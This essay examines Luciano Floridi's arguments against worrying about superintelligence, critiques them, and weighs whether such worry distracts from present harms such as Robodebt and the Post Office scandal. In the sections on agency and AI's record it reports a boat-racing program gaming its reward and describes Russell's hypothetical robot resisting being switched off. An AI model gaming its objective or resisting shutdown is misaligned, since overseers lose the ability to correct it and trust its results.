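# Luciano Floridi's case against worrying about superintelligence, and its place in European AI ethics

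## Floridi, his essay and the two camps he criticised

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher of information and digital technology. Since at least 2015 he has argued that superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, is logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that people who worry about it neglect the harm digital technology already does. These claims are separate, because worrying about superintelligence could be harmless even if it is a remote prospect, and could distract from more urgent problems even if it is a realistic one. Floridi nearly always makes them together, most famously in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which the online magazine Aeon published on 9 May 2016.

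At the time, Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford and director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute. He is now at Yale, where he is founding director of the Digital Ethics Center and holds a chair in the practice of cognitive science. He is also a professor of sociology at Bologna. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview of 10 September 2026 with ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, he still rejected talk of superintelligence and said he had not changed his mind.

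### The infosphere and the fourth revolution

Floridi's technical work belongs to a field he calls the philosophy of information, on which he has planned a series of four volumes. In the preface to *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the first half of the fourth volume, he summarises the series' starting points. Semantic information is data that are well-formed, meaningful and true. Knowledge is relevant semantic information, correctly accounted for. Human beings are the only known "semantic engines", things that handle meanings as well as signs. His view of AI depends heavily on this last thesis, because it allows for machines that manipulate signs very successfully without understanding them.

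Floridi uses "infosphere" to mean the whole environment of information, including everything that carries or processes information and the relations among those things. It includes paper archives as well as cyberspace. Floridi says he "hijacked" the word years ago, and it appears in the title of the fourth chapter of his 1999 book, *Philosophy and Computing*.

In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), a book for general readers, Floridi describes four revolutions in how people see their own importance. Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world, and Freud from the centre of rationality, by showing that much of the mind is hidden from its owner. Freud had listed these three himself in 1917. Floridi adds a fourth, begun by Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, which removed people from the centre of the infosphere. They now share it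 with devices that do more and more tasks better than they can. A phone can beat a chess master, and software predicts what shoppers will buy. Floridi thinks the success of these devices should make people reconsider what is special about themselves precisely because the devices are, he insists, "no cleverer than a toaster".

### Good's intelligence explosion and the alarms of 2014

The fear Floridi set out to dispel is usually traced to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker alongside Turing at Bletchley Park. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion"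 would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Turing had voiced a similar worry in 1951, when he warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if its makers could cut the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

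Between October 2014 and January 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates publicly voiced concern about AI. Floridi (2022) quotes them, with sources, in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to summoning a demon, and suggested national or international oversight. Hawking thought that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Gates was more measured, expecting machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later.

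These remarks came with little argument. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was also at Oxford, made the argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Floridi's 2015 article mentions neither Bostrom nor Good. The 2022 version mentions Bostrom in a footnote, next to a recommendation of a review that Floridi says shows the limits of such books. Floridi was answering the public alarm much more than the book behind it, and whether his replies are fair depends on which of the two the reader has in mind.

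### How the argument grew, 2015 to 2026

The Aeon essay reworks *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, which Floridi had published a year earlier in the Spring 2015 issue of the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. The earlier paper contains most of the argument, both mocking names and many of the same sentences. ("H.A.L." stands for "Humanity At Large", a pun on the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) *Future of AI 5* (2016), a blog post on "Singularians" with the same date as the Aeon essay, opens with an update crediting Floridi's 2015 paper with broadly the same idea.

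In between, Floridi (2016) published a newspaper version, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, in the Financial Times on 25 January. He left out the mocking names and argued directly against Musk, Hawking and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that AI would outstrip human comprehension and control by 2045.

For Aeon, Floridi wrote a new opening that compares the future of AI to a dark room, where a sensible person turns on the light to avoid the furniture instead of panicking about monsters. He added Good's passage, the three celebrity quotations and the recent case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn from Twitter after 16 hours because users had taught it to spout Nazi slogans and conspiracy theories. He also toned the language down a little, from calling any concern about superintelligence "laughable" in 2015 to saying that people "should not lose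 sleep over" it. The essay ends with five tasks that the 2015 article lacks. AI should be friendly to the environment and friendly to people, its stupidity should serve human intelligence, its predictive power should serve freedom, and it should make people more human. These tasks are similar in spirit to the ethical framework that Floridi wrote two years later, as first author, for the European initiative AI4People.

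Floridi published an enlarged version of the article in 2022 in *Lavoro Diritti Europa*, an Italian journal of labour law. He added the pandemic, climate change and the game-playing program AlphaGo, and spelled out his claim that AI has separated successful action from intelligence, which he had only sketched before. He also made his forecast firmer, and experts who say that superintelligence is "not yet" possible now annoyed him, because if they were right, people ought to panic at once.

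The 2022 article is probably a chapter that Floridi wrote for *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and then cut. It refers to a Churchill quotation "that I used in the preface to this book", and the 2023 book's preface contains that quotation, which is about people shaping buildings that then shape them. None of the thirteen chapters in the publisher's list matches the article, and Floridi doesn't list it among the earlier publications on which he based them. But he says that anonymous reviewers recommended removing several short chapters, which he put online instead. However, he describes the cut chapters as applications of the book's second, ethical part, and this article is more about what AI is.

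Floridi's latest book, *La differenza fondamentale* (2025), is entirely about the separation of action from understanding. It came out in Spanish in 2026 as *Esto no es inteligencia*.

### Singularitarians

Floridi calls believers in "true AI" the Church of Singularitarians. True AI is his term for machines with real general intelligence, like those in films, and in 2022 he equates it with artificial general intelligence. "Singularity" is another name for Good's explosion. The Church, as he describes it in 2015, has three dogmas:

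1. Superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk that it will dominate them.
3. A primary duty of the present generation is to ensure that the singularity either does not happen or turns out benign.

Floridi sees in this all the elements of an apocalyptic religion, in which Good fights Evil, time is short, and salvation is at stake. He also notes that believers prefer predicted dates that are near enough to frighten people but far enough away that nobody will be around to see the predictions fail.

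The religious comparison works as satire but is rather inaccurate. Hawking said "could" and Musk said he was guessing, so neither committed himself to the first dogma in those remarks, though Gates comes close to it. It is also possible to accept one dogma and reject another. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is likely may still accept the duty to prepare, because even a small chance of so great a loss can justify precautions.

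In 2022 Floridi reworded the first dogma so that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible" in the future, which some believers take to mean the foreseeable future. Presumably he wanted to include people who retreat from "it will happen" to "you cannot rule it out". Taken literally, though, the new wording also includes Floridi, since he says in the same article that true AI is not logically impossible. To exclude himself from the Church, he needs a notion of possibility that requires more than freedom from contradiction, and his case for implausibility has to supply it.

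### AItheists and the quarrel with Searle

The opposing Church, the AItheists, argues that AI is just computers and that computers are just Turing machines, Turing's abstract model of a device that follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols. It holds that such machines are "syntactic engines", which respond to the shape of symbols and never to their meaning, so they cannot think, know or be conscious. This is a position in the philosophy of mind, but Floridi's AItheists also conclude that since there is no AI, AI can cause no problems, and everyone can relax and enjoy the gadgets.

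Floridi disputes the last step but accepts much of the rest. The Financial Times column itself says that a Turing machine has no understanding or consciousness, and lacks the intelligence "even of a mouse".

Floridi's example of an AItheist was John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher famous for the Chinese room thought experiment. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, looks up incoming Chinese symbols in a set of instructions and sends the right symbols back. The person gives correct answers without understanding any of the Chinese, and Searle holds that a computer running a program is in the same position.

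Searle reviewed Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle argued against Bostrom that computers have no will and so pose no danger unless people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. He also objected to Floridi's book, arguing that reality cannot consist of information because "information only exists relative to consciousness".

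According to Floridi, the review portrayed him as a believer in true AI and a metaphysician who thinks reality is intrinsically informational. He called both claims nonsense. In a letter to the Review, which his publisher's blog also carried, he wrote that the smart technologies of the fourth revolution were ordinary artefacts without understanding, not "unrealistic" AI. On metaphysics, he claimed to know only that people now conceive of the world informationally, and said that, like Kant, he did not know what the world is like in itself.

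Searle's published reply criticised Floridi's metaphysics and did not discuss the question of true AI. He quoted Floridi's suggestion that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". Searle wrote that this was false if Floridi meant that the world is informational, and trivial if he meant only that people's concepts of the world are. He added that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had discovered things that exist whatever anyone thinks of them, while information depends on a conscious mind. He also said he could find nothing like Floridi's view in Turing's work.

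On AI, Floridi has the stronger case against Searle, because he never claims in his letter or the later articles that computers think. On metaphysics they are more evenly matched. The line Searle quoted includes the proviso "once we interpret the latter informationally", which supports the Kantian reading. But Floridi was still writing in 2023 that reality is "best understood as the totality of information", which a reader could reasonably take as a statement about reality itself. Turing's 1951 remark about a humbled species is also somewhat closer to Floridi's fourth revolution than Searle allowed, although Turing expected thinking machines to be what humbled us.

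Searle and Floridi met on a panel in October 2016, recorded in PhilVideos' *A Discussion of Artificial Intelligence with John Searle and Luciano Floridi*. According to *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit*, a report of the conference in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, they agreed that people could in theory build a thinking, conscious machine one day. Both held that science must first learn how the brain produces consciousness, and that it was still far from doing so. Searle had also conceded that people can misuse computers, which is the danger Floridi puts first. Searle therefore poorly fits the description of a complacent AItheist who thinks machine thought is impossible and sees nothing to worry about.

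### The middle position

In the Aeon essay, Floridi writes, "Good philosophy is almost always in the boring middle." His own middle position is that true AI is logically possible, but nobody has any idea how to begin building it. He thinks the changes digital technology is making to friendship, privacy, work, law and war deserve attention, and that philosophers who dismiss computers as glorified typewriters miss them all. His most strongly felt complaint against Searle seems to be that the review missed these changes and "entirely failed to grasp" what the book was about.

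Floridi's view of the nature of machines is much closer to the AItheists' than to the midpoint between the two camps. In 2015 he wrote that he agreed with much of Searle's AItheism. In 2022 he borrowed Hubert Dreyfus's image that climbing a tree is no first step to the moon, and a few pages later he listed Dreyfus's books among the AItheists'.

Floridi supports his middle position with Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But Turing's own views fit that position poorly. He proposed his test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, to replace that question with a better one, and he expected machines to pass it by 2000, as Floridi's own column notes. Floridi also answers the question with "utterly implausible" in all the long versions, which could not be an answer if the question had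 no meaning.

By 2026 Floridi described the two camps differently. In the interview with ISSNAF, he does not mention the AItheists and instead criticises enthusiasts who promise a panacea and "catastrophists" who announce an existential risk. He says both groups take AI for an intelligence on its way to surpassing people.

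## Is superintelligence too implausible to plan for?

Floridi relies on five arguments rather than a single proof that superintelligence will never come. He was already making most of them in 2015, and they vary widely in quality. His points about logic are sound but settle very little. His account of what AI is, the most original part of the case, helps his opponents more than he seems to notice.

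### The Four Horsemen and the teapot

People who worry about superintelligence sometimes say that if such a machine appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi accepts this, and in 2022 he went further than Hawking's "could" and wrote that the trouble would be certain. But he objects that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, whose arrival would be even worse. By 2024 he was using zombies as his example. A conditional statement like this can be true without giving anyone a reason to act, because that depends on how likely the "if" part is.

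At other times the worriers say that superintelligence could happen. Floridi replies that this "could" means only that the idea contains no contradiction. He borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody should believe in the teapot just because it can't be disproved. Floridi contrasts this "could" with the one in "an earthquake could happen", said by someone who lives in Japan.

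Both points are logically right, but few of his serious opponents argue only that superintelligence is possible. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. This is weak evidence. Floridi lists failed expert forecasts, such as Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, and he warns against asking people who have financial reasons to say yes. Even so, the survey provides an estimate, and anyone who rejects it should offer a better one.

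A small calculation shows why. Suppose a programme of safety research would remove one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and that the same money spent on clean water would save 100,000 lives for certain. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the research saves on average

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × p = 80,000,000 × p lives.

At p = 1 in 10, that is 8 million lives, and the research is a far better use of the money than the water. At p = 1 in a million, it is 80 lives, and funding the research would be a disgrace. The two options break even at 1 in 800. These numbers are invented, but any realistic version of the choice has a break-even point. Two people can agree about the Horsemen, the teapot and the value of clean water, and still disagree about what to fund because they assign different values to p. Floridi grants the size of the loss, so the remaining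 disagreement is almost entirely about p, which he never states.

Floridi's comparisons don't establish how unlikely superintelligence is either. He likens it to inheriting $10 million from an unknown relative, to aliens hiding among us, to being the first immortal human, and to a calculation that would outlast the universe. Unknown relatives do occasionally leave people money, but the calculation will never finish. The probabilities of these events differ by many orders of magnitude, and the point at which planning becomes worthwhile could easily fall between them.

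Floridi has a reasonable defence here. If any tiny chance of a huge loss justified spending, anyone could demand money by describing a sufficiently awful disaster. He mocks "better safe than sorry" on these grounds, since it would also oblige people to carry a wooden stake in case of vampires. This argument works well against a probability of one in a trillion, but it doesn't show that the probability for AI is anywhere near that low. Superintelligence, unlike the teapot, is also something large companies are trying to build.

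Floridi says that to change his mind, someone would have to point to "something in our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" that makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. This is a fair demand, and his remaining arguments are reasons to think nobody can meet it.

### Turkeys and S-curves

Floridi says that when other arguments fail, believers turn to mathematics, especially Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2015 he accepted that the trend might well continue for the foreseeable future. By 2022 he thought it no longer held without significant innovations.

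His main point is more general: exponential growth often stops. He quotes a joke from The Economist, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 in 2014. If the trend persisted, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows an S-curve instead, which starts out looking exponential and then flattens. The standard example is the logistic function:

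f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, and t₀ is the moment when growth is fastest and the curve is halfway to the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

f(t) ≈ (L × e^(−k t₀)) × e^(kt),

which is ordinary exponential growth. Early measurements therefore reveal k, and they reveal L × e^(−k t₀) as a single number, but they can't separate L from t₀. A curve with a much higher ceiling and a later midpoint looks the same at the start.

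Suppose a quantity that follows an S-curve stands at 1 today and is doubling every two years. In ten years it will reach about 31 if its ceiling is 1,000, and about 32 if its ceiling is a million. The difference is plain only after twenty years, when it will reach roughly 506 with the lower ceiling and 1,023 with the higher one. The S-curve is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who extends a line on a chart to the date of the singularity, as Kurzweil does, but it gives no reason to think that the line will flatten below human ability.

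People know that a turkey can't grow to the size of a planet because they know enough about bones, hearts and lungs. The shape of the growth curve adds nothing to that knowledge. Floridi needs comparable knowledge of what limits AI. He mentions that components melt if they get too small, but that is a limit on chips, not on what people can do with them. Human performance isn't a general limit either, since he says himself that machines beat people at chess and Go.

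Also, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relied on machines getting better at designing machines, not on Moore's law. That process might flatten too if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, but the turkey graph can't show whether it will.

### Adding zeros

Floridi also argues that AI has no intelligence to build on. Current and foreseeable technologies, he wrote in 2022, have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and adding zeros to zero still gives zero. He says nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. He adds that every computer, including quantum computers, works within the limits of a Turing machine, and that nobody seems able to explain how something conscious, intelligent and empathic could emerge from one.

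The arithmetic is circular. If "intelligence" means understanding, and machines have none, then more of the same may add up to nothing. But Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by the intellectual activities it can perform, and by that measure machines have been above zero for decades. The limits of Turing machines don't support Floridi's argument much either. They concern which functions a computer can compute, and nobody has shown that people can compute any others.

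The claim that nobody knows how to build true AI is more serious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers it in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a story from nuclear physics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

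Floridi dislikes arguments like this. When a colleague told him that people should take the singularity seriously because they had once wrongly thought flight impossible, he answered that one could say the same of immortality. He is right that a sceptic's past mistake doesn't make any particular invention likely. Szilard's case supports the narrower claim that "nobody knows how" describes what people know today and can stop being true very quickly.

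Our limited understanding of how intelligence works may also matter less than Floridi thinks. The developers of large language models trained networks on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain handles language, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had programmed individually. Understanding intelligence would help engineers build it, but they have made a lot of progress without that understanding.

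### Agency without intelligence

Floridi thinks AI separates acting successfully from understanding, rather than combining machines with intelligence. People used to assume that successful action and understanding went together. As he told ISSNAF in September 2026, even a sheepdog rounding up sheep has some grasp of the point. He says AI systems now translate, diagnose and check legal documents with no grasp at all.

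He explains their success by what he calls enveloping. In robotics, the envelope is the space within which a robot can work reliably. To wash dishes, for example, people build a box with hot water and rotating arms rather than a humanoid robot that stands at the sink. Floridi thinks people have been adapting the whole world in the same way, filling it with sensors, applications and data until it suits machines that understand nothing. In his view, memory, in the form of algorithms and huge datasets, then outperforms intelligence at tasks such as landing an aircraft or finding the cheapest fridge.

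Floridi's treatment of the game-playing programs is less convincing. AlphaGo fits his account well, because it learned from about 30 million recorded moves. But its successor, AlphaZero, learned only from the rules and from games against itself. Floridi compares AlphaZero to a pair of knives that sharpen each other, but that describes a machine improving without human examples to remember.

He concludes from this that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded". This doesn't follow, because the best-known arguments for the danger don't require machines to understand anything.

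Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open whether it would be conscious. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that almost any level of this skill can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also argues that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, because a system will usually achieve its goal better if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets more resources. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, without malice.

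Stuart Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he writes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters." He thinks the danger is that people will give a very capable machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, even if it has no wish to live, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

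Floridi himself gave a good illustration of this. In an interview by Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, he imagined playing chess against an AI when the fire alarm goes off. The person leaves the building, and the machine keeps playing until it burns. He meant this to show how stupid the machine is, and it does, but it also shows a machine pursuing its goal while ignoring everything the goal leaves out, which is what worries Stuart Russell. The chess program is harmless only because chess moves affect nothing outside the board.

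Floridi therefore grants most of what Bostrom and Russell need. He says that machines act successfully without intentions or mental states, and that they do so in more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. An "objective" in Russell's sense requires no mental state, since it can be a number that engineers have built the software to maximise. Floridi can still deny that such systems will work outside their envelopes. But he also says that people keep extending the envelope ("We are digitising the world to fit AI"), so on his own account this barrier is getting weaker.

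Floridi's remaining option is to call a badly chosen goal a case of human stupidity, which he says is what people should fear. Russell would probably not object, since he too blames the people who set the objective. Their views are closer than Floridi's mockery suggests, but if Floridi takes this option, he can no longer say there is nothing here to worry about.

Engineers have met the problem on a small scale. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Although its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It did no harm because it acted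 only inside a game. But it pursued a badly chosen goal capably, and it didn't need to understand boats or races to do so.

### Could any performance count against him?

Floridi calls his opponents' view irrefutable because, he says, reason and evidence don't constrain it. The same charge could be made against him. In a 2025 conversation with Public Seminar, he said that we can learn "nothing, and I mean nothing" from an AI system's output about the nature of its source or the process behind it. His example was that we can't tell from clean dishes on a table whether a person or a dishwasher washed them.

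He also asked his interviewers to imagine a million-piece jigsaw on a transparent screen. From the front, a viewer sees Raphael's *The School of Athens* taking shape and assumes that whoever is assembling it knows what the picture shows. The AI is behind the screen, where every piece is white, and it matches the pieces by shape alone.

If this is right, no poem, proof or conversation could ever show that a machine understands. The thesis can still be tested, because the jigsaw is a claim about how the machine works inside, which researchers can examine. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had built an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's choice of moves changed to match. Floridi could reply that this is only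 more syntax, but a system that reconstructs the board from a list of moves is doing more than his white pieces suggest.

At least some of his opponents' views are easier to refute than Floridi allows. Kurzweil predicted true AI by 2029, and Floridi made fun of him for choosing a date just after his eightieth birthday. Yet in 2024 Floridi complained that such claims come with "no timeline". By 2026 he was telling ISSNAF, correctly, that predictions with dates can be checked.

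The larger difficulty is that Floridi defends two theses at once. The first is that machines don't understand, and perhaps no performance could count against that. The second is that machines will not come to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Performance is the main evidence on the second, so he can't defend it by pointing out that performance may not count against the first.

### The aubergine bet and the Turing Test

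Floridi has made one formal bet. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI believed a computer would be close to passing the Turing Test within five years. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised in 2015 to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing Test competition, before 16 July 2018. He invited Gates, Hawking, Musk and Schmidt to take the bet with a food they disliked. No program won the medal, so Floridi won the bet.

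It was a good bet against Schmidt's timetable, but a narrow one. The gold medal required a program to handle sound and images as well as text, and most of the entrants were hobbyists' chatbots. When Floridi noted in 2022 that there was still no winner, the contest had not been held since 2019.

The 2022 article makes the stronger claim that no AI has ever passed the Turing Test, which Floridi calls "a really, very low bar". He argues that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence, just as passing a driving test is necessary but not sufficient for being a safe driver. All the programs, he writes, keep failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s.

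Within three years, a language model had passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran Turing's original three-way version with nearly 300 participants, some of them students at the University of California, San Diego, and others recruited online. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person.

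Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, about the same as chance. Both models were instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

Some of this supports Floridi. He has long complained that the judges often fail the test themselves by asking questions that reveal nothing, and nearly a quarter of these judges chose ELIZA over a real person as the human. GPT-4.5's lower score without a persona also suggests that it passed partly by acting well. But the experiment included ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a weak program, and mostly they could. GPT-4.5 cleared a bar that Floridi called very low but that 1960s techniques still don't clear.

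Floridi can fairly say that passing the test was never enough to prove intelligence. But if failing it is evidence that machines lack intelligence, passing it must be at least slight evidence that they have some. If output shows nothing about its source, as he said in 2025, then the years of failure he cited in 2022 were not evidence against machine intelligence.

### AI's record and Floridi's answer in 2026

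In 2022 Floridi forecast that machines would perform more and more tasks, including some beyond human abilities. That broad forecast has held up very well, but his remarks about how limited the machines are have not. As late as 2024 he said that anyone outside the industry with real exposure to AI knows it is "not really very good at all".

Mathematics is a good place to test that remark. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems in that year's contest for the world's best school mathematicians. One of the systems, AlphaProof, solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, a version of Google's language model Gemini reached the gold-medal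 standard working in ordinary language.

Floridi's theory can accommodate these results. In the ISSNAF interview he lists "advanced maths" among the things AI does without understanding anything. Lean is also about as good an envelope as anyone could design, since it lets a machine find out whether a step is valid without knowing what the step means. People also set the problems, and Floridi thinks that deciding what is worth producing remains up to us. But the results are hard to reconcile with the abacus comparison. If a machine with zero intelligence can solve a problem that only five of the contestants solved, then zero intelligence in Floridi's sense puts no obvious limit on what machines can do.

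Good's argument is about machines improving machines, so AI's part in AI research bears on it more directly. An early example is AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write programs, test them and build on the best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. One small gain isn't an intelligence explosion and doesn't guarantee a larger one, but it is the kind of evidence Floridi asked for in 2022, and it makes Good's mechanism look somewhat more plausible.

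Floridi could counter that AlphaProof could start only after people had translated the problems into Lean, which is a literal form of enveloping. The later Gemini model didn't need that help, but contest problems are short and self-contained and have known answers, unlike most intellectual work. A superintelligence in Good's sense would have to surpass people in all intellectual activities, and today's systems don't.

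Floridi's current answer is much the same as his old one. In September, *No debemos intentar frenar la IA, sino sumarla de manera inteligente* (Fontevecchia, 2026) summarised his view that AI is agency, not intelligence, and that it acts and has effects without understanding anything. In November, he told the news agency Italpress (2026), in *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa”*, that there is a "good fear" of AI, because it is an extremely powerful tool. He said the real fears are about who controls what, about data and about the environment.

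In *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, an interview posted by Garcia (2026) that appeared on 3 December, Floridi attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to misinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. He accepts that the change AI brings is "surprising" but insists that nobody should call it intelligence. Stuart Russell's argument is about what the machines do, so following that advice would not affect it.

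## Does worry about superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Floridi has argued since 2015 that attention to superintelligence takes attention and resources away from problems people already have. This is a causal claim, so researchers can test it with surveys, budgets and news coverage. The best evidence so far suggests that it is wrong about the general public. There is much less evidence about funders, regulators and newspapers, and Floridi may be closer to right about them.

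### The "rich-world preoccupation"

In the 2015 article, Floridi wrote that he used to find Singularitarianism funny, like wearing tinfoil hats. He stopped finding it funny when famous and intelligent people joined in, and when he came to see it as "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget the world's real evils, including famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters. In 2020 he complained that people who call AI the greatest threat to humanity talk as if wars, famine and global warming "were science fiction, or just negligible nuisances". Micaela Simeone's literary analysis *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022) quotes this passage and sets it against Bostrom's writing.

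By 2022 Floridi was using Musk's phrase for AI, "our biggest existential threat", to describe climate change instead. He quoted 2019 figures from UNICEF and the World Health Organization that put the number of people without safely managed drinking water at 2.2 billion and the number without safely managed sanitation at 4.2 billion. He wrote that it is "immoral" to speculate about Hollywood scenarios in such a world.

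Floridi also complains that worry about superintelligence misdirects blame. The serious risk, he wrote in 2015, is that people will misuse digital technology at the expense of much of humanity and the planet. This is the point of his pun on HAL and "Humanity At Large". Someone watching for a rebellious machine may overlook the people who built it, bought it and used it against others. This could happen even if AI's harms received as much attention overall as before.

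Floridi's alternative is the five tasks at the end of the Aeon essay, each of which he explains briefly:

1. Make AI environment-friendly, which for Floridi includes using it against poverty, war and financial crises as well as environmental disasters.
2. Make it human-friendly, so that it treats people as ends and never as mere means, a rule he takes from Kant.
3. Make its stupidity work for human intelligence. Automation will destroy and create millions of jobs, and everyone should share the benefits while society bears the costs.
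4. Make its predictive power work for freedom and autonomy, so that marketing, nudging and crime-fighting never undermine human dignity.
5. Make it make us more human, because people shape their technologies and the technologies then shape them.

These are aims more than a programme, and Floridi doesn't say who should pursue them or what should be given up for them. But they show that he wants people to use AI more, and for better purposes, which is one reason alarm about it annoys him so much.

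In late 2026 Floridi was attributing the alarm to people's motives. A September item about him was titled *La trappola dell'Apocalisse e i veri rischi dell'IA* (Italpress, 2026), or "the trap of the Apocalypse and the real risks of AI". In November he complained in New York that big tech had sold too many promises, according to the headline of *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (Italpress, 2026). In the December interview that Garcia posted, he blamed propaganda and greed, among other things.

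Greed may well explain why the theory of an AI apocalypse is so prominent, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting it as powerful. But greed can't explain where the theory came from, because Turing and Good both stated the worry decades before there were AI companies with anything to sell. We also can't tell from the motives of the people who repeat the theory whether it is true, or whether it distracts anyone from present harms.

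### Dignum's three scandals

The best recent statement of the distraction claim is *No, AI will not kill us all*, posted on the blog Thinking in Public on 12 September 2026. The author is evidently Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, since she mentions "my own husband, Frank Dignum". She had been answering journalists from at least five countries who asked about AI armageddon.

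Dignum thinks headlines about AI "taking control" are irresponsible because they suggest that AI has a will of its own, which it doesn't. She argues that they move attention from the people responsible "towards something that no one can hold to account". An AI agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, and people provide all of these. If a company gives an agent broad permissions and nobody supervises it, she says, the company has failed at governance. She gives three examples of the effects of such failures.

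In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, the authorities relied on an automated risk system and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. A disproportionate number had a migration background. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the state took some of their children into care.

Australia's Robodebt scheme issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices to people who had received benefits, based on averages of their income. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would count earnings in weeks when they had none and calculate a debt. A Royal Commission found that the scheme had caused serious harm, including deaths.

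The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters because its accounting software showed money missing from their branches. The software was faulty, and nobody in charge was willing to question it.

These cases illustrate Floridi's point about human stupidity better than his own example of a chatbot that learned to praise Hitler. None of the systems was intelligent in any sense, and Robodebt's central step was dividing one number by another. The cases also support Dignum's point about accountability, because officials in all three scandals trusted a computer's output over the word of the people affected.

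These cases are poor evidence of distraction, though. The Post Office brought its prosecutions between 1999 and 2015, mostly before Musk and Hawking raised the alarm about superintelligence. Robodebt came later, but Australian officials probably would not have checked their averages even if newspapers had written less about Bostrom. In January 2024, two months after the British government hosted a world summit on the dangers of advanced AI, a television drama brought the Post Office scandal its greatest burst of public attention and led the government to promise a law to clear the victims.

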